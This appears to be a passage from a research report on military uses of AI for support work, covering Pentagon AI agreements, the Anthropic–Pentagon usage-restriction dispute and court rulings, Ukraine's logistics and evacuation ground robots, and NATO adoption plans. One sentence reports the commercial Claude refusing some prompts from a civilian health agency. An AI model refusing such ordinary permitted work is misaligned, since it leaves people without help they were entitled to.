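The number of agents is even weaker evidence, because an agent takes little effort to create and the total includes any that their makers never opened again. Staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks in April, and by 1 May the Pentagon was claiming hundreds of thousands.

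Some of this work is not clearly support. "Planning" could mean next year's training budget or next week's operation. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a GenAI.mil task force is already working with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Combat units do a lot of ordinary paperwork, but they also write plans for attacks.

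France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI in December 2025 to use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. In China, a military hospital began using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army can run them on its own computers, where the company can't see or limit how it uses them.

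### Changing the use without changing the model

Arming a cargo robot means obtaining a gun and bolting it to the deck, whereas moving a language model from invoices to intelligence reports means connecting it to different documents and giving the right people access. Within one network, an administrator might do this in an afternoon, without buying anything or making a change that a weapons lawyer would notice.

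Moving AI models to another network takes more work. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced on 1 May 2026 that the Pentagon had made separate agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, to put their AI on classified networks. The stated purposes were warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", which means office work. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend these models across its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

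The model's training can also cause it to refuse some requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. National security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov. Switching from office to intelligence work may therefore require a different version of the model, but that is still far less work than building a new system.

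Claude was put to operational use before office use, the reverse of the order one would expect if support work led to combat use. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by February 2026 their uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Steckler describes its later role in speeding up Maven. Claude never reached GenAI.mil.

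Gemini fits the expected order better, since it was on GenAI.mil five months before the May agreements. The Department of War cited the portal's 1.3 million users when it announced the agreements, but this shows only that office use helped officials make their case. Google had built Gemini for the commercial market, and Claude was already in use on classified networks, so the Pentagon could probably have put Gemini on those networks without GenAI.mil.

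### Company rules before the dispute

Companies' usage policies can restrict military AI where rules made by states don't, and these policies cover office work as well as weapons. But a company can change its policy at any time.

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, which ruled out an army payroll assistant as well as a missile. OpenAI then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The new policy made military support roles possible because it depended on the task rather than the customer's field.

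In February 2025, Google removed from its principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018 after employees protested against its work on Maven. Google justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

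OpenAI first banned all military use of its models, then banned only weapons work, and by February 2026 had a contract for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks. This sequence resembles the slippery slope that critics fear, but it doesn't show that office work caused the later steps. Competition between the companies and pressure from the Pentagon could also explain them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

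The most public argument about AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an office platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

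On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

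Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. On weapons, he argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He added that, to the company's knowledge, the two restrictions had never hindered the military's use of Claude.

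Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. He also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto.

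Both sides said they didn't want these uses now, but they disagreed about who should decide if that changed. The Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, answers to elected officials. This is a serious point in its favour, especially on surveillance, where the company was trying to fill a gap that Congress could close. The weapons restriction is easier to defend because manufacturers often know best where their products fail. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the move. That weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto, although an army that has built a supplier's model into its planning can't replace it quickly.

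### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after imposing the label, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on its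 newer model, Mythos.

On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second label by two votes to one. It ruled that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude in its information systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the label, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported.

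Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

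The Pentagon can currently exclude Claude from its own systems, but the August ruling rejects the much wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Neither court prohibited "any lawful use" clauses. The California court said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so the Pentagon can keep requiring the clause from every company that wants its business.

### What "any lawful use" does to the line

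A contract can restrict an office tool to office work by listing the permitted tasks or prohibiting certain others. An "any lawful use" clause removes that limit, leaving only the law and the Pentagon's own policies to restrict how the tool is used. No American law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026), and the Pentagon's directive on these weapons sets up an approval process but does not ban them. Because Hegseth's order applies to all AI contracts, a company that only wants to sell AI for handling invoices has to accept the same clause as one that sells targeting software.

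OpenAI accepted the phrase but added conditions, which it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The table compares these conditions with Anthropic's terms and the agreements of 1 May. OpenAI also signed one of the May agreements, but whether its February terms carried over is not public.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Eight companies, 1 May 2026 |
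|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security work | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Not published |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Not published |
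| Helping a person choose targets | Not ruled out | Not ruled out in the published wording | Not published |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only hosting, OpenAI's own filters and staff | Not published |

OpenAI argues that its terms protect better than Anthropic's did, and its argument has some merit on enforcement. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and says this rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board.

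The contract's wording is a weaker safeguard than the hosting arrangement. The weapons clause applies only where law or policy "requires human control", while the Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not mean the same thing. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. But in the published text, only the sentence on testing cites the directive by date, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy", which the Pentagon writes itself.

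Both companies' restrictions on weapons cover machines that act without a person, which is close to the line drawn in the Geneva treaty talks. Neither company tried to separate support from combat, so these restrictions permit everything from payroll to target lists. If the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Claude could still have drafted travel forms on GenAI.mil and helped to process targets in Maven.

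In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of the eight agreements and for an account of how the Pentagon decides which model to use for which job. The second request may be more useful for tracing a model's move from supply paperwork to operations, because a contract that covers every lawful use may allow that move without a new contract. The only records may then be changes in access settings and usage logs, which the public never sees.

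## How Ukraine supplies its front with ground robots

The public record is clearer for Ukraine's ground robots than for the Pentagon's office software, because Ukraine's defence ministry counts the robots' missions and publishes the totals. It counted more than 203,000 missions in 2026 by the end of November. People appear to have driven most of the robots by remote control.

Ukraine turned to ground robots because aerial drones had made the roads to the front dangerous. According to the Lowy Institute (2025), the zone in which drones attack vehicles and people grew within a year from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20. Getting to and from a position became the most dangerous task at the front, and units lost so many pickup trucks on supply and evacuation runs that they ran short.

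### From the depot to the trench

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the supply chain that the robots joined. Large trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear. Soldiers move the loads onto pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern of movement Russian reconnaissance can detect. A robot takes over at the last point an ordinary vehicle can reach at tolerable risk.

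Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot battalion, compared its supply work to Glovo, a food-delivery app, in an interview with Koval (2026), *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*. The battalion receives orders, runs them through its software, schedules them and sends out the robots.

The crew then matches a robot to the load, which may be ammunition, water, food, batteries or building materials. A heavier load needs a bigger battery and shortens the robot's range, an officer of the 125th Brigade said in LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026). The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms), according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* that the National Guard has now received a car-sized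 robot that can haul 1.5 tons or evacuate three wounded soldiers at once.

Officers choose the time along with the route. They look for a "window of opportunity" based on the weather, enemy activity and what the robot can do. Swamps and steep slopes stop some models, and mines or barriers can stop any of them. Darkness makes the robot harder for drones to find, but it also makes it harder for the driver to see the ground.

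Rivero lists four ways to connect the driver to the robot. Line-of-sight radio is the simplest, but terrain blocks it and the enemy can jam it. A drone overhead can relay the signal past a hill. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it can snag or break as the robot pulls away. Starlink satellite terminals work at any distance but sometimes provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which gives the driver poor video. Ukraine's own jammers can also disrupt its robots' radio links.

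Driving a robot from a screen is slow even when the link works. In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero spent nearly 40 minutes steering a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres and switch between them. Ukrainian drivers have the same problem over many kilometres, while drones search for their robots.

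The driver typically works with a team that supervises and supports each mission, according to the Lowy Institute. Russian drones destroy most of the robots Ukraine loses. Rivero recommends that American forces escort a robot with small drones overhead to cover the driver's blind spots, and with other robots that carry jammers or air defence weapons. Ukrainian escorts can be more improvised. A photograph in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* shows soldiers from a mobile fire group helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka on 12 November.

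Someone at the trench has to unload the robot, so it reduces soldiers' time in the open but doesn't eliminate it. If the robot survives, it drives back empty or with a casualty. Workshops of 10 to 12 people inside Ukrainian brigades' drone battalions can often repair a damaged robot within hours. They also have to modify new ones. The chief engineer of the 93rd Brigade's robot battalion gets robots working that arrive unfinished from the factory, according to LB.ua's *Андрій Фокусник Фонта головний інженер батальйону НРК* (2026).

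### How DELTA records a mission

The last step is an entry in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield management system. A unit can plan a supply or evacuation mission in DELTA. After the mission, Brave1 specialists verify the result. DELTA then generates a report and calculates points by a preset formula, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

By 20 August 2026, units had used their points to order ground robots worth nearly 1.9 billion hryvnia (about $43 million) on Brave1's online market, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). A unit that uses its robots heavily can therefore replace them sooner.

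The points also buy aerial drones and electronic warfare equipment. A unit could earn points by carrying water to trenches and spend them on attack drones, or earn them by destroying Russian vehicles and spend them on cargo robots. Support equipment and weapons therefore compete for the same budget, though no technology moves from support to weapons.

The reward system also gives units a reason to log every run, including short ones they might once have left unreported, so some of the recorded growth in missions may come from better reporting. Verification should limit invented missions, but the published totals don't show how much each robot carried or how far it went. They count completed missions, so they may leave out runs in which the robot was lost before it reached the trench.

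### Evacuating a wounded soldier

Ground robots also evacuate casualties, who may be unable to help, over the same terrain as supply runs. Bidochko, drawing on a NATO paper, describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026. Commanders judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a ground robot called a Bizon. It drove about 12 kilometres to the casualty and the same distance back. A first-person-view drone hit the robot and the driver briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived.

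The mission took 12 hours, so the robot averaged about 2 kilometres an hour, including stops. Someone with severe bleeding might not live that long. Robots this slow best suit casualties whose comrades have already stabilised them, but the other options can be worse. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

Loading the casualty can be the most dangerous part of an evacuation. The 125th Brigade once left a wounded man in place for a couple of days because about 100 metres of open ground lay under heavy fire and Russian drones kept destroying the robots. The brigade eventually sent one robot as a decoy and drove another as close to him as possible. Infantry shot down attacking drones while others loaded him and covered him with a ballistic blanket. The driver then steered the robot three kilometres to safety, avoiding mines along the way. The officer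 who described the operation said his unit was willing to lose several machines, whatever they cost, to save one soldier.

Other rescues took repeated attempts. The 57th Brigade needed four attempts to bring an infantryman with a broken leg out of Vovchansk, where he had spent 275 days at his position. Another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Rivero, apparently describing the same rescue, says the robot was a Maul from the 1st Medical Battalion and that it survived a mine blast and repeated drone strikes. He says the soldier was 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, but Bidochko's account suggests 64 kilometres was the length of the whole mission.

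Units have more reason to publicise these successes than their failures. Evacuation is also a small share of the robots' work in some places. Radio Svoboda's *Ми за цей рік евакуювали близько 30 поранених* reports that a brigade near Dobropillia evacuated about 30 wounded soldiers by robot in 2026, and calls evacuation the robot unit's greatest challenge. The 93rd Brigade's battalion had brought out more than 100 wounded and dead by April, five months after it was formed.

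### The monthly count

The figures below are the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's own counts of logistics and evacuation missions. Its *Robots at work* (2026) gives the figures for January to August, and UNITED24 Media gives the latest month's figure and the total.

| Month | Missions | Growth on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 2,900 | – |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | – |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
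| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
| June | 16,664 | 19% |
| July | 19,940 | 20% |
| August | 25,143 | 26% |
| September | 28,100–29,900 (estimate) | 12–19% |
| October | 30,000–31,800 (estimate) | 0–13% |
| November | 31,769 | 0–6% |
| **January to November 2026** | **203,019** | – |

The estimates come from subtracting the other months from the total, which leaves about 59,900 missions for September and October together. October had more than 30,000 but fewer than November's record, so September had between 28,100 and 29,900. The ministry has revised some months by no more than about 30 missions.

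Robots completed a mission roughly every 80 seconds in November 2026, about eleven times the rate of a year earlier. But growth has slowed. The monthly count rose by 26 percent in August, then by another 26 percent over the next three months. Autumn mud, a shortage of robots or a shortage of drivers could each explain this.

Much of the early growth came from new users. The number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, while the average number of missions per unit rose only from about 43 a month to 54.

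The ministry used to call these missions "combat and logistical" and now calls them logistics and evacuation. The newer label is probably more accurate, because the DELTA planning tool is for supply and evacuation. If so, the count includes few combat missions and leaves out most of what armed robots do.

### Brigade claims and the national picture

Several units say robots do most of their supply work. Rivero puts the share at 80 percent for the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 percent for the fighting around Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90 percent of deliveries for the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports that in November a battalion commander gave a figure of about 80 percent for the whole Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade.

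These percentages come from units that adopted robots early and have reason to be proud of them, so they are not national shares. It is unclear whether they refer to weight, trips or positions supplied. Calculating a national share would also require an estimate of everything that reaches the front by truck, on foot and by air. Heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

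The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026. At 200 kilograms a trip, 300 tonnes would take 1,500 trips, a fifth of all the missions recorded in Ukraine that month. Larger robots would need fewer trips, but the brigade clearly accounted for a large part of the national effort. It also earned more points for robot missions than any other unit in March.

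Other units have fared much worse. In April, a scandal broke over the 14th Brigade, whose commanders had systematically left soldiers near Kupiansk without food and water while Russian strikes hit the river crossings behind them. The officer from the 125th Brigade said such cases were quite common. A robot instructor in the same corps said in May that only part of the armed forces used ground robots effectively for supply.

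The evidence on what the robots do is more consistent. About 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Engineering, such as laying mines, presumably makes up most of the rest. Khartiia, a National Guard corps that carried out an early all-robot assault, also says logistics is its robots' most important role. Ukraine's ground robots are therefore a clear case of support work coming to dominate even though armed versions were available.

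### What it costs to deliver a tonne

A robot's cost per tonne depends on its price, how many trips it survives and how much it carries:

cost per tonne = price ÷ (trips × load in tonnes)

The prices below range from $10,000 to $30,000, as given in *Small Wars Journal*, and may be high for a plain cargo robot. Rivero gives roughly $20,000 for the Zmiy, which clears mines. Robots on active parts of the front usually last only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which draws on an interview with Andrii Kopach, a ground-robot battalion commander. The table uses a load of 200 kilograms, the most Rivero gives for the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots.

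| Case | Price | Trips | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap robot, active front | $10,000 | 4 | $12,500 |
| Mid-priced robot, active front | $20,000 | 3.5 | About $28,600 |
| Expensive robot, active front | $30,000 | 3 | $50,000 |
| Mid-priced robot, quieter front (assumed survival) | $20,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

These costs leave out batteries, repairs, communications and wages, and assume that every trip delivers a full load. If the mid-priced robot is destroyed before anyone unloads it on its last trip, the cost rises to $40,000 a tonne.

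The national average must be higher than three or four missions per robot. At 3.5 missions each, the 203,019 missions in 2026 would have used up about 58,000 robots. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 in 2025, and the ministry had contracted for just over 22,000 more by August. Donation-funded purchases and repairs add to the supply, but they are unlikely to make up the whole difference. Robots on quieter routes must last considerably longer, so the last row of the table is more realistic for much of the front.

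A bigger robot that carried 1.5 tonnes and survived 3.5 trips could cost $150,000 and still match the mid-priced robot's cost per tonne. But it is a larger target, and a small trench may not need that much cargo at once or be able to hide it.

Even $10,000 a tonne is a very high price by commercial standards for the last few kilometres of a delivery, but it should be weighed against the risk to the soldiers who would otherwise carry the supplies. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms of supplies on top of a weapon and armour, a tonne takes 40 trips on foot. At $28,600 a tonne, the army then spends about $715 on robots for each trip a soldier avoids. If one trip in a hundred ended in death or a serious wound, the robots would cost about $71,500 for each casualty prevented, or $715,000 if the risk were one in a thousand. The real risk on each route isn't public, but armies routinely spend sums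 like these to protect soldiers.

The same reasoning supports the rescue that took seven robots. At the prices above, the six lost robots would have cost between $60,000 and $180,000, while sending rescue teams over the same ground would have risked several lives to save one. Ukraine's General Staff says robotic platforms have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent. That maximum could come from a single good month or sector, and the General Staff would have to estimate how many soldiers would have been hit without the robots.

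Robots reduce soldiers' exposure to danger more clearly than they save labour. The 93rd Brigade's chief engineer says it takes thirty people to keep one robot working. Many of those thirty can work farther from the enemy than a soldier carrying water to a trench, which is the point of using the robot, but an army short of people still has to find and train them. Pavlov's school for robot crews trained about 1,200 people in a year, of whom 257 were military personnel who completed the advanced course.

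Bidochko argues that Ukraine's robot fleet mainly absorbs labour and does little to increase lethality. This is right about the robots' own tasks, but less so about their effect on the army. The robots carry ammunition, and the Lowy Institute notes that they reduce the need to divert heavy bomber drones to resupply trenches. Those drones can then return to bombing, so unarmed robots can add to an army's firepower without any of their technology entering a weapon.

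### Russian supply robots

Russia also mass-produces ground robots and uses them for similar work. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that, according to Ukraine, it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 and the losses forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead. But the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally of Russian ground-robot losses since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November.

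The one-year total is larger than the total for five years that include it, so the two must count different things. The one-year total may include robots that Ukraine hit but didn't destroy, or robots counted more than once. Both figures come from Russia's enemy. They are good evidence that Russia uses thousands of supply robots and loses many of them, but not that it loses them faster than Ukraine does.

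### How much of the driving is AI

Most of these machines probably use little AI for driving. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) draws on a review of research and cases from Ukraine, Syria and Gaza, and on consultations with ten military practitioners. It found that many ground systems in Ukraine are still mostly remote-controlled. UNITED24 Media also describes the machines in the ministry's count as remotely operated.

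The best-documented exception is a supply run in the Kharkiv region by the Lava regiment, part of Khartiia. The regiment announced it on 28 October 2026, and Ukrainian media covered it again in late November. The robot drove 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route by itself, and an operator drove it for the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

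A separate robot first drove the route and mapped it in three dimensions with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The supply robot then followed the map while using cameras to detect the road, its edges and obstacles, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026). Software controlled the steering. The operator could adjust the route and set speeds for particular stretches, and took over when the robot reached dense vegetation.

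In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) notes that the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones because they didn't have to steer continuously. Kopach, whose battalion carried out the run, says the operator becomes a dispatcher instead of a driver.

The 93 percent was far above what the technology usually achieves. Kopach said in October that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions, but in his later interview he said that difficult terrain and barriers limit AI to an average of 20 to 30 percent of typical routes.

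Mapping also requires another robot to survive the route first, which is a serious drawback where robots last only three or four missions. The map is worth that risk if many later runs use it, but shelling changes the ground, and the enemy can more easily mine and watch a route that robots use often. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the lidar scan supplies the data that a delivery to a trench normally lacks, but the data start to go out of date as soon as the scan ends.

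Tencore, the maker of the TerMIT, says its AI KIT drove ground robots in a longer operation, on a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade, and that this was the first such operation in the world (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first, and hadn't named the unit. These two cases show that AI can drive supply robots in combat, but they are very few compared with nearly 32,000 missions in a month. Other units may use simpler functions, such as an automatic return to base, without publicising them.

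### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

Navigation is harder for a ground robot than for an aerial drone, which can fly over most obstacles. Small dips, fallen branches and mud can stop a ground vehicle, and vegetation hides these obstacles from its cameras. Böhm and colleagues note that satellite positioning becomes much less accurate in forests and complex terrain. The radio link is also weaker close to the ground, because hills and buildings easily come between the robot and its driver.

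Jamming makes this worse. In tests with an experimental ground robot called VIGILANT, jamming could completely block the connection to the control station. A remotely driven robot that loses its link in the open can't drive to cover or return on its own. It may sit there until a drone finds it, in the worst case with a casualty on board.

Software that can keep a robot driving for even a few hundred metres is therefore valuable, even if it can't manage a whole route alone. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, and companies are selling products to deal with that. In October the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision, which also contributed to the Lava regiment's run, introduced a module that lets ground robots navigate without GPS, according to Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026).

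Autonomy is one of several ways to deal with jamming. Units can also switch to fibre-optic cable, buy Starlink terminals or build mesh networks, in which each radio passes on signals for the others. These options need no AI and work today, which helps explain why remote control still dominates. Autonomy is more useful when every link fails, or when an army wants one person to supervise several robots.

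Drones are the main threat, and they can destroy a self-driving robot as easily as a remotely driven one. Self-driving may help indirectly by letting the crew watch for drones, but no published comparison shows that autonomous robots survive more missions.

The Lava regiment wants to use autonomous robots for evacuation next. Evacuation would be a much harder test than carrying cargo, because a wrong turn or a long stop could kill the passenger. Kopach's battalion also plans to try similar Ukrainian products and eventually have one operator direct a group of supply and combat robots.

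## How NATO and its members adopt support AI

NATO buys AI systems for its own headquarters, and its 32 member countries in North America and Europe buy equipment for their armed forces. The members do most of the buying. In its plan for adopting technology faster, NATO (2025) describes capability development as "almost entirely carried out nationally". NATO's strategies are therefore a poor guide to how many supply robots European soldiers have.

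### Principles for every use of AI

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with six principles of responsible use. The principles apply to "all types of AI applications", so they cover support roles as well as weapons. The last column of the table below shows what each principle could mean for a self-driving supply robot.

| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law | The unit follows the rules on medical transport when the robot carries wounded soldiers |
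| Responsibility and accountability | Clear human responsibility | A named officer answers for sending the robot through a village |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can understand and check | Engineers can find out why the robot left its route |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | The army tests the robot in mud before using it in mud |
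| Governability | Ways to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | The crew can stop the robot from a distance |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise unintended bias | The cameras detect pedestrians equally well whatever their skin colour |

The principles are a baseline and don't replace national law. In October 2022, NATO announced a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). The board is a forum for governments and doesn't carry out inspections. The alliance's plan for autonomous systems uses the same six principles, according to NATO's summary.

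The reliability principle suits a program that forecasts gearbox failures, because the program has a single task. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that staff use for everything from travel forms to intelligence summaries. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO distinguishes AI for specific tasks from multi-purpose models, and calls for more testing sites, standards and assessment templates. But it doesn't explain how testers should define the uses of a model with no fixed purpose.

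### NATO's own purchase was a command system

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, bought a version of Maven from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's purposes. The purchase was one of the quickest in NATO's history, taking six months from when the requirement was outlined.

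In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises, was training its staff on Maven. It called Maven the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could do.

NATO's purchase of Maven counts against the idea that support work comes first, at least for NATO itself. NATO may still have used AI for support earlier, since the Joint Warfare Centre's "first" covers only command systems. NATO's headquarters also have far fewer vehicles to maintain and supply than a large member's army does. Maven was in some ways easy to buy, because it already existed and nobody had to certify a vehicle. This fits Steckler's view that software spreads faster than machines that must sense and move.

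NATO leaders have continued to emphasize command. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (July 2026), they announced that they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models".

### The 24-month target

NATO's leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan on 25 June 2025, three months after the Maven purchase. Members agreed to aim for 24 months between identifying a need and bringing a new product into their forces. Market research should generally take three months, and testing and integration should take twelve months in total. If the steps run one after another, that leaves nine months to find the money, agree a contract and build the product.

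It is too early to judge the plan, because even a need that a member identified on the day of the summit wouldn't reach its deadline until June 2027. The target also has exceptions for less mature technology. A NATO official defended the target in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. But another official told AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications specialists, that NATO sometimes awards a contract and then finds that its requirements are "perhaps obsolete".

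Several NATO programmes are meant to help products through the process:

- **DIANA**, the alliance's accelerator for start-ups, runs a six-month programme and has a network of test centres. "Responsive logistics" is one of its six challenges for 2027.
- **Innovation Ranges** are permanent sites for testing products in realistic conditions. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden will host the first ones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO Summit Defence Industry Forum focuses on industrial cooperation*.
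- **Innovation Badges** tell buyers that a product has passed testing and security vetting at a given level of maturity.
- **Task Force X** puts mature products into operational units alongside conventional forces. Its first version was in the Baltic.
- **The Innovation Support Partnership** is meant to let members jointly buy a product that one of them has already chosen competitively, without holding another competition.

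In July 2026 NATO (2026) also published its first public list of needs for inventors and companies to address. Two of its five areas are support: logistics, and medical treatment and evacuation. The others are large land formations, air and missile defence, and deep strike. The list covers new technology of all kinds, so it shows that NATO wants better support but does not show how much of that support should use AI.

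### From a Ukrainian trench to a purchase

A lesson from Ukraine has to pass through five steps before it benefits a NATO soldier: a field report, analysis, a trial, a requirement and a purchase.

Ukrainian officers bring field reports to the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The centre opened in February 2025 as the first joint NATO–Ukraine body in the alliance's command structure. JATEC's *One Year Later* (2026) quotes its commander as saying, a year after the opening, that the centre was "still in the building phase". Colonel Valerii Vyshnivskyi, JATEC's senior Ukrainian officer, said in Ukrinform's *JATEC’s innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones* (2026) that NATO and Ukraine then had no system for exchanging classified information, and that he expected a pilot by the end of 2026. Without such a system, it is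 harder to share details that a buyer of robots would want to know, such as radio frequencies and loss rates.

NATO can analyse battlefield experience quickly. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles at the Tactical Edge*, a white paper from its Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, describes the 12-hour robot evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026. Bidochko was citing the paper by 2 September, so the centre needed about six months at most. The rescue shows that a robot can bring a casualty across mined ground, but an army deciding how many to buy also needs to know how often such missions fail.

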